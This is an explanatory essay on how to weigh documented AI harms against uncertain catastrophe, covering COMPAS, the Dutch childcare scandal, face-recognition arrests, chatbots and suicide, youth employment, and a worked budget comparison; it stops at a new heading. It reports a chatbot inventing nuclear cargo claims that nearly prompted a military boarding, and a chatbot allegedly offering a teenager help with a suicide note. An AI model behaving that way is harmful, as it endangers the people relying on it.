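# Weighing documented AI harms against uncertain AI catastrophe

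## The dispute, and an example budget decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have already hurt people. Self-driving cars have crashed, and biased hiring and lending software has put applicants at a disadvantage. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists more than 1,000 cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, according to Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). A documented harm is one that has occurred and that somebody has recorded or measured.

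Some researchers also fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning a disaster on the scale of mass death. None has happened. Experts' estimates of the probability differ by orders of magnitude, and they do not all estimate the same thing. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, whether or not those people die, while other forecasters count only deaths.

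A government department, foundation or legislature that works on both documented AI harms and possible AI catastrophe has to split its money and time between them. The dispute is over whether documented harms should come first because people know more about them.

That question became a public dispute in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 2,000 people signed it. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter focused on imaginary minds and ignored existing harms: exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to focus on "the very real and very present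 exploitative practices" of AI companies.

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected that a global priority must be urgent as well as important, and cited the ongoing pandemic and the war in Ukraine as urgent problems. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* took a similar position that year.

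The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger also put the probability that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. Ball reports this figure in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, with some exasperation that so few journalists asked where it came from.

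Within days the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were calling for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the 2023 statement, had not changed her position either. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she called the situation regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should bind it.

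Much of this dispute is about motives, which are little help in deciding how to divide a budget, because executives may profit from talk of extinction and still be right about the danger, or be sincere and wrong.

### The case for documented harms first

With the motives set aside, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The evidence of present harm is firmer than the evidence for a coming catastrophe.
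- Firmer evidence means more tractable remedies. Tractability is how much of a problem a given amount of extra effort removes.
- Money, attention and legal effort are limited.
- So present harms come first.

Hardly anyone writes it out this way. The closest example is a ranking by El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which sorts AI risks into "observable" and "speculative" and rates each for evidence and tractability. Among the observable risks, El Louadi rates labour displacement as documented and highly tractable, and bias amplification as measured and moderately tractable. Among the speculative risks, the misalignment of a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) is rated as hypothetical, with tractability near zero. El Louadi concludes that observable risks "demand immediate governance", while speculative ones pull attention towards science fiction.

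The premise about evidence is the least controversial of the three, at least in its general form. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. Their data included 209 conclusions about existential risk. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology similarly, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

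The study's sample is narrow because it includes only one podcast's guests. The study also compares optimists and pessimists about extinction risk, which is slightly different from comparing people who prioritize present harms with those who prioritize future ones. Even so, it gives a reason to doubt that a longer list of incidents would end the dispute, since neither LeCun nor Yampolskiy is arguing about which incidents have occurred.

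The premise weakens once specific harms are classed as "observable". El Louadi lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" under current impact, but this is a forecast of job losses, not a documented harm. The entry for superintelligence misalignment, "none observed", describes the record as of November 2025. By September 2026, Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), argued for the same priorities as El Louadi but accepted that a recent hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the question of rogue AI agents deserved investigation.

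The most alarming case in the Jacobin article is also hard to classify as either a documented harm or an uncertain catastrophe. A US military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces mobilised to board it, and aircraft had taken off before officials looked into the report and cancelled the operation. The error is documented, but the story is frightening mostly because the error might have started a war.

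The weakest premise is that better evidence of a harm makes it easier to remedy. In El Louadi's own ranking, the concentration of power in a few firms is "quantified" but has "low" tractability. A health department can know exactly how many people a disease kills and have no treatment for it, and a builder can fit a fire door that works without knowing the chance of a fire. The premise still has some merit, because when a harm recurs every year, an agency can try a remedy, count the injuries afterwards and drop the remedy if the count doesn't fall. An agency can't test remedies this way when it is trying to prevent a single event that has never happened.

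Money is clearly a limited resource, but attention may work differently. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants five headlines about AI as an existential threat, showed others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and showed a control group none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the studies. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In one study, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, but a larger follow-up did not reproduce this drop.

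So a reader can apparently worry about documented AI harms and a possible catastrophe at the same time. But the experiments measured how members of the public felt just after reading headlines, and an agency that spends more of its budget on one problem has less for the other.

Doubts about AI catastrophe make present AI harms relatively more pressing, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that they do the same for poverty, global health and climate change. An agency that chose what to fund based on firm evidence and tractability might therefore stop funding work on AI altogether.

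### The case for guarding against the worst

The premises of the opposing argument are that the stakes are extreme, that nobody can justify a precise probability, and that under some decision rules, a person facing such stakes and uncertainty should guard against the worst outcome. One such rule is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) says that most experts who warn of extinction from AI do not claim a high probability for it, but argues that international law obliges states to act anyway. The paper relies on the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before science has established it. Its best precedent comes from the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when the human cause of warming was less settled than it is now. Robert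 van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, said that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

Irreversibility is a major consideration here. Engineers can study a car crash and change the software, but as Grey and Segerie observe, nobody could learn from the mistake after an existential catastrophe. They report that some researchers therefore want to prevent unlikely, extreme outcomes *alongside* work on current harms, which is a milder demand than putting catastrophe first.

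The argument gives no reason to adopt its rule that the worst imaginable outcome should decide every choice. A person can agree that the stakes are enormous and the probability unknown, and still reject that rule. Opponents of AI regulation do reject it. Druzin and colleagues cite an industry group that dismissed a California safety bill as forcing developers to write speculative fiction.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

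How much force the opposing argument has depends on what kind of ignorance the chooser is in.

*Risk*, in the technical sense, means that the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, an insurer pricing a policy for a 40-year-old driver has claims records for thousands of similar drivers, so it can say how many in a thousand will crash, though not whether this driver will.

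*Ambiguity* means that the possible outcomes are known but no single probability for them is justified. For example, someone who buys a used car with no service history from a stranger knows that the gearbox will either last the year or fail. The buyer could defend a 5 percent or a 30 percent chance of failure about equally well.

*Deep uncertainty* is ambiguity so wide that people also disagree about the model, the possible outcomes or their value. For example, three siblings inherit a house on a low-lying coast and must decide whether to keep it for their grandchildren. They disagree about how the sea will change and what the town will become, and one of them doesn't think a house is a good thing to leave anyone.

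Druzin and colleagues draw a roughly similar distinction for science. For some activities, scientists agree that a danger exists. For others, they accept that a danger is possible but cannot say how likely it is. For a few, they dispute whether there is a danger at all, and the paper puts extinction from AI in this last group. That seems right, and it makes the siblings a closer comparison than the car buyer. A forecaster who gives 5 percent and one who gives 0.01 percent often have different accounts of how AI works, so averaging their numbers would hide most of what they disagree about.

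Deep uncertainty also includes outcomes that nobody has thought to list. The economists Grant and Quiggin considered a regulator choosing between an action with well-understood consequences and one whose consequences depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) turns their case into a formal condition. It multiplies the weight the regulator puts on unlisted events by the assumed gap in welfare between the two actions if such an event occurs. The well-understood action is better if this product exceeds the other action's advantage across the listed events. The result therefore depends on the assumed gap. Grant and Quiggin's reasoning applies if most surprises are unpleasant, and someone who expects AI to bring many pleasant ones has no reason to accept that premise.

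### One budget, two programmes

An invented case with fixed numbers makes it easier to see the assumptions each argument depends on. An agency has money for one programme, and two teams have applied.

Programme A addresses a documented harm that kills 200 people a year, or 5,000 over 25 years. The remedy has passed its tests and prevents 20 percent of these deaths, so Programme A prevents 1,000 deaths over that period.

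Programme B works on a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population, by 2050. It lowers the probability of that catastrophe by one ten-thousandth of its value. If the probability is 1 percent, B brings it down to 0.9999 percent. That looks like nothing, but the number of lives is very large. The natural way to compare the programmes is by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

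| | Deaths expected without the programme | Share prevented | Deaths prevented in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 5,000 | 20 percent | 1,000 |
| Programme B, catastrophe at 1 percent | 8,000,000 | 0.01 percent | 800 |
| Programme B, catastrophe at 5 percent | 40,000,000 | 0.01 percent | 4,000 |

The programmes are made up, but the two probabilities are the median expert forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Both give the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

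At 1 percent, A prevents 200 more deaths than B, but at 5 percent, B prevents four times as many as A. Only the estimate of how dangerous AI will be has changed. The agency's records on the documented harm are as good as before, and the remedy works just as well.

All the premises of the case for documented harms hold for this agency: the evidence for A is firmer, its remedy is 2,000 times more tractable, and there is money for only one programme. Yet at 5 percent, expected value still favours B. Anyone who would still fund A needs the further premise that preventing 1,000 deaths with near certainty is better than preventing 4,000 in expectation. Many people would accept that premise, because at 5 percent B has only a five in a million chance of making any difference, and otherwise the agency will have spent its whole budget without saving anyone.

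A supporter of B relies on a number that is just as hard to defend. A's 20 percent comes from tests, but B's one ten-thousandth is assumed. If the true figure were one hundred-thousandth, B would prevent 400 deaths in expectation even at the higher probability, and A would be the better choice in both cases.

The example also counts only deaths, and counts a death in 2049 the same as one next year. It leaves out much of what Gebru and colleagues object to, such as exploited workers and concentrated power. It also leaves out the future generations that would never exist if a catastrophe ended in extinction, who are the main reason some people would choose B.

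## Checking harms traced to one system

The case for putting documented harms first rests on the evidence for them being firmer. Whether it is firmer depends on the harm, because a famous case can still have large gaps in its record. Five questions find most of the gaps:

1. Did the harm happen?
2. Did the AI system cause it?
3. How many people did it affect?
4. How badly did it affect them?
5. What would have happened without the AI?

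The last question is easy to skip. An AI system usually replaces something, such as a judge's hunch or a witness's memory, and those are sometimes wrong too. The harm the AI adds is the difference between its errors and theirs.

### COMPAS, a score for reoffending

Some US courts use COMPAS, commercial software that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the scores of more than 11,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. They concluded that the score was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, denied this.

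ProPublica's journalists grouped defendants by whether they reoffended within two years. Among those who did not, 44.8 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had a medium or high score. These shares are the false positive rates. The opposite error favoured white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, nearly half of white defendants had a low score, compared with about 28 percent of Black defendants.

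Northpointe instead looked at how often defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. The rate was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, so a judge who saw such a score would learn much the same thing about a defendant of either race.

Both sets of figures come from the same data, and neither side miscalculated. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that a tool generally cannot satisfy both kinds of fairness at once. To see why, suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group X will reoffend, but only 20 of the 100 in group Y. A tool flags 60 percent of the future reoffenders in each group as high risk. A flag also means the same thing in both groups, since 60 percent of the people flagged in each go on to reoffend.

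| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 30 | 12 |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 20 | 8 |
| Share of people with a flag who reoffend | 30 of 50, or 60 percent | 12 of 20, or 60 percent |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50, or 40 percent | 8 of 80, or 10 percent |

Someone in group X who will never reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag as the same sort of person in group Y, even though the tool may know nothing about groups. The general relation is:

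false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders that the tool catches. If v and c are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ. The tool's designer could make those rates equal by flagging 24 more people in group Y who would not reoffend. But then only 12 of the 44 people flagged in that group (27 percent) would reoffend, so a flag would be much weaker evidence of reoffending there than in group X. In practice the conflict goes away only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes.

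ProPublica's data also contained an error that nobody seems to have pointed out for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates on which defendants took the COMPAS assessment. ProPublica's arrest records ended in March 2016, so they covered less than two years for anyone assessed after 1 April 2014. The journalists correctly dropped the later defendants who had not reoffended, but they kept 998 who had. This raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent.

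ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the error did not affect that group. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 extra people had about the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders.

Northpointe's reply holds up less well in the corrected data. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 55 percent of Black defendants and 49 percent of white defendants reoffended, a gap of six points instead of four. The score also looks less reliable, because 48 percent of all the people rated medium or high risk did not reoffend, compared with 39 percent in the faulty data.

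This evidence does not show how many people COMPAS harmed. The data contain 1,282 people who had a medium or high score and did not reoffend, but such a score doesn't always lead to jail. Barenstein says it is unclear how much judges use the score when they set bail, though he cites a study by Cowgill that found some effect at the thresholds between risk categories. There is no comparison group of defendants whom judges assessed without the software, so we can't tell whether judges working alone would have had a wider or narrower racial gap. "Reoffending" here also means a new arrest, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups comes from policing.

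So the most famous case of algorithmic bias has excellent evidence of unequal errors and very little evidence of the damage they did.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands nobody disputes the damage, and the uncertain part is how much of it to put down to the algorithm.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefit to check. Officials then reviewed by hand the applications it scored highest. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed an application could not see why the model had scored it highly.

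A flag from the model led only to a review. The repayment demands that came after the review ruined families. If a parent had failed to pay part of their own contribution, or could not prove that they had paid it, officials demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Officials thought the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Officials also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which shut those parents out of ordinary repayment plans.

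A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but the state later recognised more than 30,000 as victims.

Those totals do not separate the families the model selected from other families, including some it cannot have selected. The compensation scheme covers benefits paid as far back as 2005, eight years before the model came into use. In one notorious case in 2014, officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud and cut off benefits to a few hundred of its clients as a group.

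Without the model, officials would still have picked families to check, by tip-offs or some cruder rule, and would have bankrupted them over the same small errors. There might have been about as many victims, though perhaps fewer of them foreign nationals. If the model had been used with a proportionate repayment rule, the same families would have received a letter and a modest bill. Much of the blame for who came under suspicion therefore belongs to the model and the people who chose its inputs, while the law, the officials and the court account for most of the severity. Counting 26,000 families as victims of an algorithm overstates its share of the harm by an unknown amount.

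### Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, had never been to Maryland when guards at a military base found that Maryland police had warrants out for her. She spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, describe how it happened. Someone had impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed a security-camera image to a mailing list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran it through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name. Detectives compared the photographs by eye and thought the two women looked alike. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, and nobody looked into a name written on one of the fraudulent cheques.

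Yu and Wessler listed 14 such arrests in April 2026, with names and places. By June the count had reached 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), which announced a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber. Other counts differ widely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026, while Dillon's lawyers give more than two dozen since 2019, according to News4Jax (2026). The April list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was arrested in 2024. In November, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed him to sue the detective behind the arrest.

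The true number is probably higher than fifteen. A case gets onto a list like this only if a lawyer or reporter hears about it, and someone whose charges prosecutors quietly drop may never learn that software identified them.

The bigger gap is that nobody knows how many arrests followed a face recognition match, so nobody can say how often the technology leads to a wrongful arrest. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to find that number and gave up. They found about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies up to April 2023, but state and local police do most of the searching, and nobody systematically counts those searches. The best figures on how many police forces use the technology stop in 2020, when 54 of 268 sampled cities did. They classed the trend as "unclassifiable", which seems right, because fifteen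 known errors are compatible with both an error-prone technology and a very accurate one. There is also no matching figure for how often police arrest the wrong person in similar cases on the word of an eyewitness alone.

The evidence on causation is better, and it points to both the software's false match and the detectives' failure to check it. Only the software connected Williams to a bank in Maryland, but if the detectives had checked the match, they would have lost only an afternoon. The same failure recurs throughout Yu and Wessler's list. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was visibly not pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man police wanted. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

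In at least seven of the cases, police sought confirmation by putting the software's candidate into a photo line-up and asking a witness to choose. The software had picked that face because it resembled the suspect, and the other faces in the line-up resembled the suspect less, so the witness tended to choose it too. The witness's choice therefore added little independent evidence.

Police forces often have written rules against relying on a face recognition match. According to the Kentucky lawsuit, the department's own policy allows face recognition only as a source of leads (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Police had described Dillon's result as a 93 percent match, but the Florida sheriff's office that runs the search system told reporters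 that its results "are never 'matches'", Good Morning America reported.

The Federation of American Scientists calls errors like these as much human as machine. That is fair, though it slightly understates the machine's part. Face recognition finds people who look like the suspect, so its mistakes are unusually convincing. Better software may not help much with this. Most of the people in the known cases are Black, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked algorithms now perform very similarly across demographic groups in government tests. Fairer algorithms could reduce the racial skew, but they would still pick out innocent people who look like the suspect.

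### What incident databases can show

Journalists, lawyers or a parliament spent years examining COMPAS, the Dutch scandal and the face recognition arrests. For most other harms, the only record is an entry in a public database, and two such databases supply most of the totals people quote.

Volunteers submit material, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which submissions describe an incident. The database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), and 1,460 by mid-2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from only 123 named contributors.

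The other database is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. By mid-2026 it listed 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards", which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. It is larger mainly because it is automated, with a language model sorting clusters of news stories into incidents, hazards and everything else. The system processes news in four-day windows, so a single case with an arrest in March, a lawsuit in June and a verdict the next year may well be counted as three incidents.

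Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

A single entry can also cover more than one victim. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 896* covers wrongful arrests after face recognition and mentions at least eight people. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for the chatbot cases, they found 12 entries for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of those instances came from two broad entries, one of which concerned an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

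Press coverage determines which harms enter the incident databases. Somebody has to notice a harm, connect it to an AI system, record it and tell someone who will publish it, and cases drop out at every stage. A driverless car that kills a pedestrian in California will almost certainly be included, but a credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't be. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about 1,901 AI incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, makes a similar point about gradual harms, since a child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot seldom produces an event that a newspaper can report.

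Coverage also changes from year to year, which makes trends hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes two opposing biases. When AI is in the news, people report more incidents. As AI becomes routine, each incident gets less attention and more go unreported. The paper suggests that under-reporting has a much larger effect.

Even a perfect count of harms doesn't show how often they occur for a given amount of use. Driverless cars are the best example because US law requires their operators to report crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the cars drove an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4. The mileage is partly extrapolated from figures that Waymo published, and the crash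 reports include some duplicates, but neither problem looks big enough to reverse the fall.

Which figure matters depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to ride in a driverless taxi should look at the rate. An agency dividing a budget mostly needs the total, because 1,021 crashes leave more injuries to prevent than 537 did, however many miles the vehicles drove. The agency also needs to subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, but no incident database records those.

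These databases can still show that a type of harm exists and how it comes about. Mengesha and colleagues also argue that so many incidents go unreported that even a database with duplicates gives a reasonable minimum for most harms. But an agency that treated the totals as measurements could overestimate or underestimate the harm, and the choice between Programme A and Programme B shows by how much.

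Programme A's 1,000 prevented deaths depend on the recorded toll of 200 a year. If that figure came from press reports that missed half of the deaths, the true toll would be 400 a year and A would prevent 2,000 deaths. If the figure is complete, but half of those people would have died without the AI and the remedy prevents only the deaths the AI adds, A would prevent 500. That is fewer than the 800 deaths B prevents in expectation when the chance of catastrophe is only 1 percent. At 5 percent, B prevents 4,000, more than A in either case.

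## Checking harms spread across many people

Anyone can follow the steps from a security-camera image to Kimberlee Williams's six months in jail. Many other harms that people attribute to AI can't be traced this way. If a company hires four graduates this year instead of five because it uses a chatbot, the fifth graduate gets the same email as the other rejected applicants, and neither she nor a journalist can tell that AI was involved. Researchers can only find a harm like this by comparing large groups of people.

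Prevalence and causal effect are easy to confuse in these comparisons. *Prevalence* is how common something is in a group. A *causal effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the suspected cause. The prevalence of illness or injury among patients in a hospital's emergency department is close to 100 percent, but the hospital did not make them ill or injure them.

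### Chatbots and suicide

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". That is about 1.2 million of the more than 800 million people who use ChatGPT every week, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI says a million ChatGPT users talk about suicide* (2025).

The 1.2 million figure is a prevalence, so it includes people who were already suicidal and told ChatGPT how they felt. In the United States, about 1.4 percent of adults made a suicide plan in 2023, according to the National Survey on Drug Use and Health. If the same share of ChatGPT's users make a plan each year, and they mention it to the chatbot in five or six weeks of that year, OpenAI would find such messages from roughly 0.15 percent of users in any given week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

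ChatGPT could cause or prevent many suicides without changing that share much. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, so about 72,000 such deaths would be expected among 800 million people even without chatbots. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1 percent, it would cause about 720 deaths a year, and it would prevent about as many if it lowered their risk by 1 percent, perhaps by persuading some of them to call a helpline. Either change would be too small to notice in the world's suicide statistics.

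Lawsuits give better evidence about individual cases. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. Their complaint quotes messages in which the chatbot offered to help him write a note. OpenAI replied in court that Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true. The chat logs record what the chatbot wrote, but they can't show whether he would have lived without it.

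Randomised trials could in principle measure the effect, but the existing ones are far too small and short to count deaths. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. However, the researchers randomised only the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation. Participants chose how long to spend on it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

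In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating problems access to Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, and put the others on a waiting list for comparison. The people with Therabot improved more. But clinical staff supervised the chatbot, so the trial is a poor guide to how a general-purpose chatbot affects a teenager using it alone.

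Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, such as worse delusions. The true number may be much higher because clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots, but this study had no comparison group either.

Chatbots have very likely contributed to at least one suicide, but nobody knows how many deaths they have caused or whether they have caused more than they have prevented.

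Suppose Programme A's 200 deaths a year counted people who discussed suicide with a chatbot and later died, but its remedy could prevent only deaths the chatbot caused. If the chatbot caused fewer than four in five of those deaths, A would rank below B even with the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent.

### Young workers

The evidence on jobs is much better, though researchers still disagree about the cause.

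Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI, then followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 percent of its old level instead of 110 percent). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the payrolls show no widespread job losses.

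Brynjolfsson and colleagues say plainly that this is not an estimate of AI's effect, and their own checks give three reasons for caution:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs tend to need a degree. When the researchers adjust for this, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halves, from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is better if something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. The larger one is better if AI replaces the very knowledge that universities teach, because the adjustment then removes part of AI's effect.
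- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations had boomed in 2020, so some decline was likely anyway. Of a 30-point relative fall since then, about 13 points only undid the boom.
- **Other data.** In a national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 2.2 points by 2024, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. The survey's margin of error includes zero.

The economists Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed and suggested other causes, including interest rates, which began to rise a few months before ChatGPT appeared. But adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap.

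Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring, since firms may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million hires in four countries and argued that it is premature to blame AI, because the jobs most exposed to AI are often jobs people can do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to their payroll data and found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement may therefore come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

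Two findings support AI as a cause. The gap kept widening for more than three years after the pandemic boom unwound, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), which uses US administrative records instead of ADP's, also found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state.

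A French study shows how a headline can present a correlation as cause and effect. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), written for the Banque de France, France's central bank, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hires fell 28 percent in the most exposed jobs and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, or about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed jobs. Delacroix (2026), in *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés*, reported this as AI stealing 75,000 jobs a year from young graduates.

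But fewer hires doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. Young people in the most exposed occupations also left permanent contracts 23 percent less often, compared with 6 percent less often in the least exposed. If a translator doesn't move to a rival agency, there is one fewer hire and one fewer departure, but the same number of translators have work. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Fewer openings still hurt people looking for their first job, but 75,000 is not a count of those people.

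Findings from other countries are mixed. A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). An earlier Statistics Canada paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's potential exposure to AI. Norway should be a good place to look for an effect because 35 percent of its workers used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe. Researchers there used three methods and found no evidence that AI makes young workers particularly vulnerable (Norwegian SciTech News, *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet*, 2026). In Sweden, however, researchers at Örebro University think generative AI partly explains a significant drop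 in youth employment.

AI probably explains some of the American gap, but possibly half or less. That is still much firmer than El Louadi's figure of 300 million jobs "at risk", which matches a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast of how many full-time jobs AI could expose to automation. Exposed jobs don't always disappear. In the ADP data, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

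### Election deception

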